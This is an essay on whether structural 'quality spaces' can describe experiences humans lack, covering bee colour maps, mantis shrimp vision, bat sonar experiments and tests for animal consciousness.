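BPS Research Digest's *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (2019) quotes the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza as comparing blind people's grasp of "red" with anyone's grasp of "justice", both of which come from hearing and reading the word. For *Non-visual colour*, Jonauskaite, Gierlinger and colleagues (2025) interviewed blind people and a man without colour vision. All of them knew a lot about colour and even had colour preferences, but colour was more abstract to those who had never seen it.

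Philosophers often illustrate what is missing with a story by Frank Jackson. Mary learns every physical truth while growing up in a black-and-white room, then leaves and sees a red tomato. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* explains, the argument is that she learns what it is like to see red, so the physical truth can't be the whole truth. Paul Meehl had earlier compared two people with complete knowledge of the brain, one of them blind from birth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, he found it intuitive that only the sighted one would know what red looks like.

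Lee's four sources of concepts explain why Mary can't form the concept of how red looks. She has seen black, white and many greys, so she can extrapolate to a grey she has missed. But hue is a dimension she has never experienced, and she can't reach it by extending or combining the greys. Learning every purely structural fact about colour experience, including every distance on the map, wouldn't give her the concept either.

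Jackson's other character, Fred, sees a colour that nobody else can see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however much we learned about Fred's brain, we still wouldn't know what that colour was like for him. But we might learn where it belonged on his map of colours.

None of this requires us to reject physicalism. Jackson himself later changed his mind, the New Statesman (2025) reports, because he came to doubt that the experience of colour could be a by-product of the brain with no physical effects. If it were, the new experience couldn't have made Mary gasp at the tomato. A physicalist can say that she has found a new way to think about a brain state she already knew. Someone who thinks that experience is nothing but structure has to say, similarly, that she already knew the structure and now knows it in a new way.

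Knowing the structure of colour experience would help Mary once she was outside. If she were shown twenty unlabelled coloured patches in random order, she could judge which looked alike, draw her own map of the colours and compare it with the one in her textbooks. She already knows light from dark, so she could use the lightness of yellow to align the two maps. If colour space is irregular enough, she could work out which patch was red without seeing a tomato or anything else she knew to be red. But she would have to look at the patches first, because she could not learn from her textbooks what any of the colours looked like.

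A comparison between senses would help even less. John Locke told of a blind man who announced that he finally understood scarlet, which he said was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke meant this as a joke at the man's expense, but *Aligning sensations* (Spence and Di Stefano, 2026) shows that the match is surprisingly popular among people who can see. Spence and Di Stefano think this may be partly because people find both scarlet and trumpets rousing. If so, the blind man had learned something true about scarlet, but nothing that distinguishes it from other rousing things, such as a fire alarm. Spence and Di Stefano know of no research on whether someone born blind who gained sight would pick out scarlet as the trumpet's colour.

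They also quote the art historian Ernst Gombrich, who advised people comparing the senses to look for "structural relationships within a scale or matrix" rather than likenesses between single elements. A blind musician could use his advice because she knows that a scale eventually returns to a note with the same name, which gives her a model for a series of hues that leads back to red. She could learn from it that hues form a circle, which is what Lee promises, without having to believe that red sounds like anything.

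### Can anyone check the description?

In *The difficulties of developing an objective phenomenology*, Bîclea doubts that Nagel's plan can work, at least for now, partly because nobody has access to the qualities of another person's experiences. A man might tell his friend that an apple has the red she remembers from a certain rose. To improve their vocabulary, they need to know whether they mean the same shade, but they can never compare their experiences. Bîclea argues that without that feedback, they can't tell whether their new language works.

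This is a serious problem for a language of qualities, but less so for Lee, whose structural facts don't require the two friends to share any quality. It also concerns checking a description, not understanding it. Structural descriptions do allow some feedback, since one friend can ask the other to repeat a comparison between three reds and see whether the answer changes. Bîclea himself accepts that people can say, for instance, that a rose smells more like a violet than like a lemon. He uses this to argue that qualities aren't wholly indescribable, but the comparison also describes a small part of a quality space.

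His other reason is that some qualities may be hidden even from the person who has them. He borrows the philosopher David Armstrong's example of a lorry driver who "comes to" after many miles and realises that he has no awareness of having driven them. The driver must have registered the bends and the other lorries, or he would have crashed. Bîclea concludes that the driver had qualities he couldn't access at the time, and that some people may have qualities they can never access, for which nobody could invent concepts.

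This matters only if the driver consciously experienced seeing the road, because otherwise a description of experience could ignore those miles without leaving anything out. If he did experience it, a map drawn from his reports would be missing some of his experiences. A discrimination test might detect them, since he steered correctly round every bend, but it would give the same result if he had experienced nothing.

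## What can experiments show about senses that humans lack?

An animal can't describe what it perceives, so experimenters have to find out from its behaviour which things it can tell apart. They usually use food to do this.

*Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) describes an experiment on whether mantis shrimps, which are small marine predators, can tell colours from grey. The researchers trained each animal to fetch cable ties that had a filter of its assigned colour on the end and a piece of shrimp hidden inside. They then offered it a coloured tie alongside one or two grey ones, and fed it only if it took the coloured one first. The greys ranged from light to dark so that the animal couldn't succeed just by picking the darkest tie, and the test ties were new and had never touched food, so it couldn't rely on smell. The mantis shrimps still tended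 to prefer the middle tie when there were three, and the researchers had to allow for this in their results.

To find a threshold, the experimenter makes the wrong option more and more like the right one until the animal's score falls to a preset level, such as 75% correct when there are two options.

An animal that keeps beating chance must be able to tell the options apart somehow. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the animal may be ill, full or about to moult. Its senses may also have changed. Streets and colleagues found that their mantis shrimps got worse at telling colours from greys over several weeks under artificial light, probably because the animals' eye pigments had changed. The animal may also see the difference and ignore it. Mantis shrimps can learn colours, but *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color* reports that they recognise objects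 by shape.

### A colour map for bees

Honeybees, like humans, have three types of colour receptor, but one of theirs responds to ultraviolet light, which humans can't see. *Multidimensional Scaling of Color Similarity in Bees* (Backhaus, Menzel and Kreißl, 1987) maps the similarities between twelve colours for honeybees.

The researchers trained one bee at a time to find sugar water on discs of a single colour. They gave it so little at each landing that it had to visit the discs five to ten times to fill up. After six to eight trips from the hive, it chose the right colour 90–95% of the time. The researchers then removed the food, showed the bee all twelve colours for three minutes and counted its choices. A bee that finds no food on the colour it was trained on also tries others, most often the similar ones.

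The counts give comparisons like those in a triad test. If a bee trained on colour *k* makes 20% of its choices at colour *i* and 10% at colour *j*, it prefers *i* to *j* two to one. Backhaus and colleagues converted each such share, *p*, into a difference between two distances:

*z*(*p*) = *d*(*k*, *j*) − *d*(*k*, *i*).

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations corresponding to *p* on a bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, which means the two colours are equally far from *k*, and a share of 84% gives about 1. Testing every triad separately would have taken 660 tests. Backhaus and colleagues tested a sample of pairs separately and found no significant difference from the results with all twelve colours on display.

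Multidimensional scaling gave a good fit with two dimensions. The researchers interpreted these as hue and saturation, defined for the bee's own receptors, though they thought that contrasts between blue and green and between ultraviolet and blue-green would fit equally well. The distances followed a "city-block" rule, under which the difference between two colours is the sum of their differences on the two dimensions. For example, colours that differ by 3 in hue and 4 in saturation are 7 apart, whereas the straight-line distance would be 5.

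The fit alone doesn't establish that hue and saturation are the bee's dimensions. A different rule, which counts only the larger of the two differences, fitted nearly as well. In two dimensions, the two rules are equivalent after rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them. The choices could therefore come from a bee that compares colours by hue and saturation, or from one that compares them by two mixtures of these. Backhaus and colleagues preferred the first description because its axes matched hue and saturation better. That is a reasonable way to choose labels, but it borrows the dimensions from human colour science, when one might have hoped to discover them from the bee.

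Brightness was missing from the map. The bees ignored it when choosing where to feed, but Backhaus and colleagues cite another experiment in which bees of the same species, flying towards light, distinguished lights that differed in intensity by 13.5%. This difference gives some experimental support to Rosenthal's suspicion that different learned responses would give different measures of similarity.

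His own method would include brightness again, because any response that reveals a difference counts towards a map of just noticeable differences (JNDs). That map would show everything a bee can tell apart. The feeder experiments instead mapped what a bee treats as alike when it is looking for food, and a bee that knows flowers look brighter in sunshine has good reason to ignore brightness.

The two methods may still agree about the dimensions they share. *Spectral Sensitivity of Photoreceptors and Colour* describes a solitary bee, *Osmia rufa*, that discriminates colours better than the honeybee. The researchers used a model of the bee's receptors to calculate the number of JNDs between colours, and the numbers matched the bees' choices. For this bee, then, the number of JNDs seems to be a good measure of similarity, as Rosenthal would expect, although the researchers did not measure the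 JNDs one by one.

Chittka et al. (1992) describe how such work combines anatomy and behaviour. Researchers first calculate how strongly each colour excites each receptor. They estimate the distances between colours from the animal's choices, then look for a way of combining the receptor signals that would produce them. The choices show which differences the animal uses, out of those its receptors allow it to detect.

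Backhaus and colleagues conclude that bees represent colour in a way "not basically different from our own subjective experience". If this means that the bees' choices fit dimensions like human hue and saturation, the evidence supports it for the twelve colours tested, most of which were in the blue-green region. The evidence can't show that ultraviolet looks to a bee as violet looks to a person, or that bees have any conscious experience of ultraviolet.

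### Twelve receptors and coarse colours

Humans have three types of colour receptor, which give them three dimensions of colour. Most animals have between two and four types, but some mantis shrimps have twelve, which might give them twelve dimensions of colour. In *A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp*, Thoen, How and colleagues (2014) tested whether the extra receptors improve the animals' colour vision.

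Yong (2014), in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*, explains the procedure. Thoen showed a mantis shrimp the ends of two optic fibres, each glowing in a different colour, and rewarded it for attacking the right one. She then changed the other colour until the animal could no longer tell them apart. According to Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told*, she trained four to seven animals to recognise ten colours. They needed larger differences in wavelength than animals with far fewer types of receptor, as figures collected by Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, show:

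| Animal | Smallest difference it detects, in nanometres |
|---|---|
| Human | 1–8 |
| Butterfly | less than 1 to 15 |
| Goldfish | 3–20 |
| Honeybee | 5–20 |
| Mantis shrimp | 15–25 |

Each range covers different parts of the spectrum. Only 12 to 20 steps of 15 to 25 nanometres fit between 400 and 700 nanometres. Guessing at the animal's colour space by counting its receptors would have given a very different result.

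Humans can distinguish similar colours with only a few receptor types because the visual system compares their signals. Light of 505 nanometres excites two neighbouring receptor types in a slightly different ratio from light of 500, and the visual system can detect the change. Marshall, who led Thoen's study, suggested that mantis shrimps skip this comparison and register only which receptors respond. Two similar wavelengths would then produce the same pattern of responses, and the animal couldn't tell them apart.

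Later experiments make this unlikely as a complete explanation. A pale colour excites nearly all the receptors, as grey does, so an animal that relied only on the pattern should confuse the two. Streets and colleagues found that mantis shrimps could tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. Wang and Marshall covered the animals' tanks with coloured filters, which gave the greys the same tint as the coloured target. Mantis shrimps trained on green still chose it over two greys on 76% of trials under green light, and those trained on red chose it on 74% under red light. Guessing would give 33%. Those trained on blue fell to 40% under blue light, perhaps because the blue target hardly stood out from the greys.

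Wang and Marshall analysed only 20 of the 69 animals they had trained. The rest didn't reach the required score in training or didn't keep it up under natural light, so the percentages describe only good learners. This doesn't weaken their main conclusion, because a few animals that reliably succeed are enough to show that mantis shrimps compare at least some of their receptors' signals.

The number of dimensions in mantis shrimp colour vision is still unclear. Tests with single wavelengths follow only one line through colour space, from short wavelengths to long, and leave out all the pale colours and mixtures. Wang and Marshall point out that animals with two receptor types usually have one place in the spectrum where they discriminate best, those with three have two, and those with four have three. Mantis shrimps have four such places between about 400 and 700 nanometres. That pattern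 would suggest five receptor types, but these animals have eight in that range. Wang and Marshall think each of the four places may belong to a separate row of the eye that compares its own two receptor types. If so, mantis shrimps may have four small colour systems side by side, and finding out whether they combine them would take tests with mixtures.

### What comes back in an echo

A bee's ultraviolet vision extends a sense people have, but no ordinary human sense corresponds to a bat's sonar, so it helps to begin with the physics of sonar.

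The farther away an object is, the longer a bat's call takes to echo back. Sound takes 5.8 milliseconds to travel a metre and back, according to *A comprehensive computational model of animal biosonar signal processing*. The big brown bat, which most of the experiments used, calls in sweeps from about 100 down to 20 kilohertz, and this wide range of frequencies makes it possible to time the echo accurately.

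The spectrum of the echo, meaning its strength at each frequency, depends on the object's shape. Most objects reflect sound from several surfaces, and the reflections overlap. *Jittered echo-delay resolution in bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)* explains that reflections too close together for the ear to separate produce notches in the spectrum at frequencies where they partly cancel. If two equally strong reflections arrive a time *t* apart, the notches lie 1/*t* apart, starting at 1/(2*t*). For surfaces 1 cm apart in depth, *t* is 58 microseconds, and five notches fall between 20 and 100 kilohertz. For surfaces 2 mm apart, only one does, at about 43 kilohertz. A smooth leaf and a rough one could therefore send back echoes with the same loudness and delay but different spectra.

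Movement changes the frequency of an echo, an effect known as the Doppler shift. If a bat and a moth approach each other at speed *v*, the echo's frequency is higher than the call's by a fraction of about 2*v*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of sound. At 5 metres per second, an 80-kilohertz call returns about 2.3 kilohertz higher. A bat could notice this most easily if it called on a steady note, as a sizeable minority of species do. Those species may well have a dimension for speed that matters much less to the big brown bat, so bat species probably don't all share one quality space, just as insect species don't.

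### How finely can a bat judge distance?

In early experiments described in Acoustics Today (2017), bats on a raised platform could tell two targets apart if one was about 1 cm further away. When they compared delayed echoes, they needed a difference in delay of about 60 microseconds, which is what 1 cm of extra distance would add. This match is good evidence that bats judge distance by echo delay.

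*Flutter sensitivity in FM bats* reports thresholds from 36 to 176 microseconds in other experiments. In *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar*, three bats needed differences of 3.2, 3.9 and 5.4 cm to tell apart simulated objects about 2 metres away.

James Simmons, a neuroscientist who has worked on bat sonar for decades, suspected that the 1 cm threshold reflected the bat's head movements rather than the limits of its hearing. A bat that leans forward by a centimetre shortens the echo delay by 58 microseconds, which could hide any smaller difference. He therefore designed a test in which the delay changes between one call and the next, before the bat has moved much.

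The bat sits at the fork of a Y-shaped platform, with a microphone and a loudspeaker in front of each arm. The microphones pick up each call, and the loudspeakers play it back after a delay as an artificial echo. The delay stays the same on one side and alternates, or "jitters", between two values on the other. The bat scans both sides and gets food for choosing the side that jitters. The experimenters then reduce the difference between the two delays until the bat chooses correctly only 75% of the time.

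*Echo delay versus spectral cues for temporal hyperacuity* (Simmons, Ferragamo and Sanderson, 2003) reports thresholds of half a microsecond or less from several such experiments, equivalent to a distance of less than a tenth of a millimetre. In the most sensitive experiment, bats detected a jitter of about 40 nanoseconds when the echoes were 36 decibels above the background noise, and about 10 nanoseconds, equivalent to less than two thousandths of a millimetre, when they were 49 decibels above it.

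### The dispute over ten nanoseconds

Beedholm and Møhl (1998), in *Bat sonar*, suggest that the bats might have been responding to a fault in the equipment. They point out that a bat's breathing and heartbeat move its body much further than two thousandths of a millimetre, and it's hard to see why evolution would have produced such precision. But they admit that these objections don't explain how the bats succeeded.

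Their explanation is an electrical fault in the equipment. The digital equipment couldn't produce delays much shorter than a microsecond, so the experimenters added analogue delay lines or lengths of cable. If a cable isn't electrically matched to the equipment at its ends, part of the signal bounces back and forth inside it and comes out late. This faint reflection slightly alters the spectrum of the echo, and the bat might learn to listen for that change. The fault would grow with the delay, so the bats' scores would fall smoothly as the jitter shrank, just as if they were detecting the delay itself. Beedholm and Møhl report that a human listener could detect the effects of such a mismatch in a model experiment.

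They also found oddities in the published calibrations. Settings of 15 and 20 nanoseconds seemed to produce delays of 30 to 40 nanoseconds. The figures for one cable implied that signals travelled through it at 350,000 km per second, faster than light. Simmons told them this was a misprint, but the corrected figure still implied a speed slightly above that of light.

In reply, Simmons and colleagues sent very short pulses through the delay lines, recorded them every half a nanosecond with microwave equipment, and found no extra reflections. They also produced the delays with different combinations of digital and analogue equipment, so two echoes with the same total delay could have very different analogue portions. If the bats had been listening for a fault in the analogue lines, their scores should have depended on the analogue portion, but the scores depended on the total delay.

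This is a good answer to Beedholm and Møhl's explanation because it tests what they said the bats were doing. It doesn't explain the physiology, however, and *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* reports that nobody knows how a bat's nervous system achieves even microsecond precision. Simmons and colleagues see this gap as a reason to study the bat's hearing more closely, but a sceptic can see it as a reason to wait for another laboratory to repeat the result.

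Even the undisputed thresholds differ greatly from one task to another, which matters more for a quality space. Suppose a bat could use the same step size at every distance up to 2 metres. Steps of 60 microseconds would give it about 190 distinguishable distances, steps of half a microsecond about 23,000, and steps of 10 nanoseconds more than a million. Rosenthal wants the finest differences an animal can detect, so he would have to use the jitter results.

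But the jitter test may not test the perception of distance at all. The bat only has to notice that something changes from one echo to the next, and it could do so without having a separate quality for each delay, as in Gert's case of the two greys. Simmons and colleagues call the 10-nanosecond figure "hyperacuity" and put the bat's ordinary acuity at about a microsecond. They did not intend the test to show how accurately a bat judges distance while chasing an insect.

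### Which dimensions would a bat's map have?

Distance is the best-supported dimension. Experimenters can vary it smoothly, and bats respond to small changes in it whether the echoes come from real objects or loudspeakers.

Depth within an object, such as the gap between its front surface and one behind it, is the next best. Both sides in the jitter dispute accept that bats can detect a gap of about a microsecond between two overlapping reflections, which corresponds to a depth of about a sixth of a millimetre. A bat might use this to tell a beetle from a pebble, or rough bark from smooth.

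| What changes in the echo | Smallest difference a bat detects | Equivalent in distance |
|---|---|---|
| The delay of a steady echo | mostly 40–80 microseconds | 7–14 mm |
| A delay that alternates between echoes | 0.5 microseconds or less (0.01 disputed) | under 0.1 mm (0.002 mm) |
| The gap between two reflections | about 1 microsecond | 0.2 mm |

It's less clear whether depth within an object needs its own dimension. A small gap between two surfaces puts notches in the echo's spectrum, and a human listener would expect to hear these as a change of timbre, like the difference between a flute and an oboe playing the same note. But Simmons has suggested that the bat's brain converts the notches back into a delay. Bats also seem to register the delay of each reflection separately, even when the two are only 10 microseconds apart. If so, the bat places both surfaces on the same scale of distance,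 and spectrum isn't a separate dimension for the bat, even though a physicist could plot it on a separate axis from delay.

The jitter experiments also provide clues of this sort by showing how the dimensions of an echo interact. These clues are more informative than the record-breaking thresholds, because a list of separate thresholds cannot show such interactions. If the equipment reverses an echo, so that every rise in pressure becomes a fall, bats treat it as if it had arrived about 15 microseconds earlier or later. Making an echo one decibel louder has the same effect as making it arrive about 15 microseconds earlier, or bringing the object 2.6 mm nearer. An experimenter can therefore offset a change in loudness with a change in delay, and the bat makes most of its mistakes when the two cancel.

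Movement complicates the map further. *Flutter sensitivity in FM bats* tested bats with echoes whose delay swung back and forth at different rates, as it might with a beating wing. When the delay swung fewer than 20 or more than 50 times per second, bats detected swings as small as 66 to 194 microseconds. At 20 per second they needed about 1,340 microseconds, and at 50 about 760. So a bat that notices a slow swing of a centimetre or so can miss one of more than 20 cm at an intermediate rate. Perhaps bats follow slow swings as changes of position and detect fast ones in some other way, with neither working well in between. Similarly, a person can follow the spokes of a slowly turning wheel but sees a blur when it turns fast. If bats are similar, flutter might need its own place on the map, but the thresholds alone don't establish that.

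A complete map would require the kind of test used on the bees. An experimenter could train a bat on one echo, then offer it two others, one differing in distance and the other in surface texture, and record which it chose. With enough of these triads, she could find out how many dimensions fit the bat's choices and whether it adds differences as bees do. She would also have to include direction, loudness and Doppler shift, and use the same bats throughout, because the figures above come from different species and different tasks. She could use the thresholds to space the echoes far enough apart for the bat to distinguish them, but close enough that it sometimes confuses neighbouring ones.

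### Timing electricity

Weakly electric fish have a sense that humans lack: they produce a faint electric field around their bodies and sense how nearby objects and other fish disturb it. *Neural timing of stimulus events with microsecond precision* reports that these fish detect timing differences of 0.4 to 1 microsecond, and that single cells in their brains respond to differences as small as 1 microsecond. The behavioural and neural measurements therefore agree in the fish, as they don't yet in the bat, which makes the behavioural threshold easier to believe. The results also show that a nervous system can reach microsecond precision, although they don't show that hearing can.

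This result is only a small start on a quality space, because it gives the smallest step along one dimension without showing what that dimension represents to the fish. The cells belong to a brain area called the prepacemaker nucleus, which suggests that they help set the rhythm of the fish's own electric discharges. A fish might adjust its rhythm to a neighbour's without perceiving the timing difference as a feature of anything, much as people adjust their balance on a moving train. To map the sense as a way of perceiving objects, an experimenter would have to reward the fish for choosing between objects that differ in size, distance or material, as she would with a bat.

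### Hearing, seeing or something else?

Bat sonar seems to be a form of hearing, since bats pick up the echoes with their ears, but it also tells them the positions and shapes of silent objects, as sight does. Simmons's *Acoustic-Imaging Computations by Echolocating Bats* describes the bat's auditory system as a sonar receiver that reconstructs images of the objects themselves.

Under Rosenthal's test, two stimuli belong to the same sense if an experimenter can turn one into the other through unnoticeable steps. The experimenter already has equipment that can alter an echo however she likes, so she could start with the echo of a moth and gradually change its spectrum and length until it became the rustle of a beetle in dry leaves. Since the bat hears both with the same ears, there is no obvious point at which it would have to notice a jump. At least at first, then, the test classifies sonar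 as part of hearing.

The series is hard to complete because a rustle has no delay. A bat judges distance from the time between its call and the echo, but a beetle rustles whether or not the bat calls. The experimenter would have to turn a sound that depends on the bat's call into one that doesn't. She could make the timing of the echo more and more irregular until it had nothing to do with the call. If the bat never noticed a step, the test would group sonar with hearing. If the bat suddenly stopped perceiving distance at some point, one might say that sonar was a separate sense, or that hearing had an extra dimension which only some sounds have. Depth in human vision is similar. People see how far away a tree is, but the blue of a clear sky has no definite distance.

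Whether sonar is called hearing or seeing doesn't change the map, since the same echoes remain distinguishable and the same changes still cancel out. But the name affects which human experiences people use to fill in the map. Someone who calls sonar hearing may imagine distance as a kind of pitch, and someone who calls it seeing may imagine a dim grey picture, though the experiments support neither idea.

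People who echolocate with clicks might help to choose between them, because they can say whether they hear the echo as a sound, feel the object as present in a certain place, or both. Nagel thought their experience might give a rough idea of the bat's. However, human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz, where the big brown bat's calls begin, and two surfaces would have to be more than about 4 mm apart in depth to produce a notch that a person could hear. A person might share something of the bat's sense of distance, but could not perceive the fine texture that the bat gets from higher frequencies. One person's report also would not prove that bats experience distance in the same way, since their brains may handle the echoes differently.

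Research on the bat's brain gives some reason for caution about "images". In *Three sonars in one bat*, Simmons, Bates and colleagues explain that different neurons respond to different echo delays, but each neuron is imprecise, neighbouring neurons overlap a great deal, and the map of distances doesn't stay in the same neurons from one moment to the next. Space and time are "folded together in an unconventional way". A human who imagined a steady sonar screen would therefore be picturing something the bat's brain doesn't contain.

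The bat's experience, if it has any, need not flicker or blur. The human eye also jumps several times a second and sees sharply only at the centre, yet a room looks steady to the person in it. The brain research does show that a tidy diagram of sonar is not enough to infer a similar picture in the bat's mind. The behavioural experiments are safer evidence about structure because they test what the whole animal can do with the echoes, however its neurons arrange them.

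Nagel recalls that their discussions prompted Donald Griffin to campaign for the scientific study of animal consciousness. In his reply to Ristau, Nagel welcomes what researchers have discovered since, but adds that our biology still limits what we can know. The experiments support both points, provided that bats are conscious and that their experience follows what they can discriminate. In 1974 Nagel could say only that sonar was some kind of three-dimensional forward perception. Anyone can now understand the more specific claim that, to a big brown bat, a slightly louder echo is like one from a slightly nearer object, even with no idea what either echo is like to the bat.

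## Does a quality space show that its owner is conscious at all?

Paint shops measure the colour of a chip with a device that shines light on it and records the reflection through three filters, which roughly match the sensitivities of the three types of cone in the human eye. The device's readings vary slightly, so it makes mistakes, as people do, and an experimenter could apply Rosenthal's procedure to it. This would produce a three-dimensional map of all the colours the device can tell apart, perhaps much like a map of human colour vision. Hardly anyone would conclude from the map that the device has any conscious experience of colour.

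A map of what a bat can tell apart by sonar also doesn't show whether the bat is conscious, as Rosenthal would agree. He compares people making perceptual decisions to measuring devices, and he treats a score above chance as evidence only that someone has registered a stimulus. Philosophers who, like Phillips, doubt that unconscious perception occurs can't infer consciousness from the map either. They would first have to show that the bat perceives the echoes rather than merely responding to them, the way the colour reader responds to the chips.

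Lee-Youngzie and colleagues describe the opposite gap in most research on the brain basis of consciousness. Those experiments compare cases with and without experience, such as detected and undetected stimuli, or waking and deep sleep. They can show which brain activity goes with having an experience, but not what the experience is like. A researcher studying bats would need both a quality space and this kind of comparison, which usually depends on asking people what they noticed.

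### A monkey that nobody could ask

In 1974, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey published a study of a rhesus monkey without a striate cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that first receives most signals from the eyes. The monkey still moved about skilfully, and Rosenthal calls its behaviour "extraordinarily detailed and natural". He describes this as blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see.

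Rosenthal uses Humphrey's monkey to argue against the marker approach, in which researchers look for similarities between an animal and conscious humans. If an injured animal limps, guards its wound and has nerves like those that carry pain signals in people, each similarity counts as a marker of consciousness. Rosenthal objects that these similarities are not evidence of consciousness unless researchers can rule out that unconscious perception produced them. Anyone watching the monkey cross a room would have taken its skill as a sign that it could see the room consciously.

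But nobody could ask the monkey what it saw. The main reason to think it lacked conscious vision is that human patients with similar damage say they see nothing, so this conclusion also relies on a similarity to humans. Kob describes a continuing debate about whether people with blindsight really lack visual experience or have some that they fail to report. The monkey is therefore not a confirmed example of skilful movement without conscious vision, but the possibility that it is one is enough to make the marker doubtful.

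A similarity is some evidence about whether an animal is conscious unless it is equally common with and without consciousness. Suppose that 90% of conscious animals would pass a test for some similarity, and so would 80% of animals that perceive only unconsciously. A researcher who began with even odds that an animal was conscious should raise her estimate to 53% after it passed. If only 10% of the unconscious perceivers would pass, she should raise it to 90%. The marker approach therefore needs similarities that unconscious perception rarely produces.

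Ludwig (2022) looks for markers of this kind by comparing conscious and unconscious processing in human vision, emotion and social cognition. He expects consciousness to serve different functions in different areas of mental life, and hopes to collect functional markers that could be used with animals and artificial systems. *Against the search for a general theory of consciousness* gives the same reason for being selective, namely that only features found exclusively in conscious cases can separate them from unconscious ones.

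The colour-priming experiments described earlier suggest a possible test for consciousness, because people can remember and describe a colour they saw but not one they failed to detect. An experimenter might therefore test whether a bat can remember the texture of an echo and use it later in a task it has never practised. Success would be better evidence of consciousness than telling two echoes apart.

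Markers chosen in this way still depend on knowing when humans are conscious of something, and researchers disagree about that. Kob reports that different groups have separated conscious from unconscious perception in different ways and have arrived at different theories. For example, in binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different picture, and people usually see one picture and then the other. Kob cites evidence that rivalry can also occur unconsciously, so this switching may not be a mark of consciousness.

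A feature that requires consciousness in humans may not require it in other animals or in machines. Most people can multiply two long numbers only with conscious effort, but a pocket calculator does it without consciousness. Inferring consciousness from such a feature is safer for animals whose brains resemble ours, such as monkeys, than for honeybees.

### When an animal misses a change

Rosenthal suggests a different test. It uses change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a picture, as in Grimes's experiment. He cites experiments by Diego Fernandez-Duque and Ian Thornton, and a replication by Laloyaux and colleagues, in which people said they hadn't noticed changes but other measures indicated that they had registered them.

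He proposes looking for the same mismatch in animals. If an animal misses a change that an independent test shows it registered, he thinks the best explanation would be that it perceived the change unconsciously and missed it consciously. An animal can miss something consciously only if it is conscious of other things, so the result would show that animals of that kind perceive both consciously and unconsciously.

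Researchers have studied both parts of the test in animals. Rosenthal cites a 2022 article by Herbranson on change blindness in species as different as chimpanzees and pigeons, and another by Wright on independent measures of change detection. He cites no experiment that combines the two parts, and presents the test as a strategy "well worth exploring".

An experiment with pigeons might work as follows. A pigeon sees two coloured bars, which disappear briefly and then return. On some trials, one of them has changed from green to blue. The pigeon has learned to peck the left disc if a bar has changed and the right disc if neither has. It then gets a second chance to earn food by pecking the bar that changed. Suppose it sometimes pecks the "no change" disc when a bar has changed, but then picks the correct bar 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. By Rosenthal's reasoning, it registered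 the change unconsciously.

However, a merely cautious pigeon would produce the same result. Suppose each bar produces a signal in the pigeon's brain that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and a change makes the signal one standard deviation stronger on average. The pigeon reports a change only if at least one signal exceeds the average for a changed bar. When forced to pick a bar, it chooses the one with the stronger signal. This pigeon would miss 42% of the changes, and on those trials it would pick the correct bar 69% of the time. If it required a signal one standard deviation stronger before reporting a change, it would miss 82% of them and still pick correctly on 73% of the misses. Both responses use the same signals, so their mismatch gives no reason to divide the pigeon's perception into a conscious part and an unconscious part.

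This is the criterion problem again, and the experimenter could adapt the method Amerio and colleagues used with people. She would show the pigeon two pairs of displays, only one containing a change, and have it pick a bar from each pair. The pigeon would then bet on one of its two picks by choosing which to be rewarded for. If it picked the changed bar more often than chance but was no more likely to bet on that pick than on its pick from the unchanged pair, caution couldn't explain the result. Such results may be hard to get, since Amerio and colleagues found no conclusive ones in people.

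A miss could also be a failure of memory. To notice that a bar has changed, the pigeon has to compare it with the bar it saw before the blank. It might see the blue bar consciously but have forgotten that the bar used to be green, while some trace of the green bar still influences which bar it pecks. In that case, it would have missed the change despite perceiving the new colour consciously.

Attention and habit raise similar problems. A pigeon watching the other bar might take in the change too late for its first response but in time for its second. If nothing changes on most trials, the pigeon may get used to pecking the "no change" disc. The experimenter can test for habit by making changes more frequent, and for lateness by delaying the first response. Rosenthal recognises the general difficulty when he says that his explanation would be the best one only if the animal were not confused.

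Even if she ruled all of this out, a deeper problem would remain. Consider a fire-safety system that sounds a siren when there is a lot of smoke and records smaller amounts in a log. When someone burns toast, the log records smoke but the siren stays silent. One part of the system has responded to a change and another part hasn't, but nobody would infer from this that the system is usually conscious of smoke. The mismatch shows only that its two outputs respond to smoke differently.

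In humans, researchers can treat verbal reports as the sign of consciousness, because people say what they noticed. The pigeon's peck is a trained response, and Rosenthal holds that a trained response can depend on unconscious perception. He would therefore need a reason to treat a peck at the "change" disc as equivalent to a person saying "it changed." If pigeons miss changes under the same conditions as people do, and if those conditions leave their second responses unaffected, as they do in people, then the first response would look more like a report.

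But that argument relies on similarities to conscious humans, so the test is itself a marker of consciousness. It could be a very good one, because it depends on a specific pattern of successes and failures that a simple detector would be unlikely to show. We would still need to argue from the human case, which Rosenthal seems to hope the test would let us avoid. A pigeon that showed no mismatch might still be conscious, since it might be conscious of everything it registers.

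### Looking for the map in the brain

Brain research might provide evidence that doesn't depend on what an animal has learned to do. Lyre, who calls his programme neurophenomenal structuralism, treats each experience as fixed by its relations to others and expects maps in the brain to preserve the structure of quality spaces. A researcher could therefore find out how humans say their experiences are arranged, look for brain activity with the same arrangement, and check whether an animal that can't report has similar activity.

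Such comparisons begin by treating the activity of a group of brain cells as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. Stimuli that affect the cells in almost the same way produce points close together. The table gives an invented example with two brain areas, each containing two cells whose firing rates change with the colour shown.

| | Area A: rates of the two cells | Area B: rates of the two cells |
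|---|---|---|
| Red | 8, 2 | 9, 0 |
| Orange | 7, 3 | 0, 9 |
| Green | 1, 9 | 6, 5 |

Each area responds differently to each colour, so a researcher could tell from either one which colour a person was looking at. But only area A preserves the similarity that people report between red and orange. In area A, red is 1.4 from orange and 9.9 from green, and orange is 8.5 from green. In area B, red is 12.7 from orange but only 5.8 from green.

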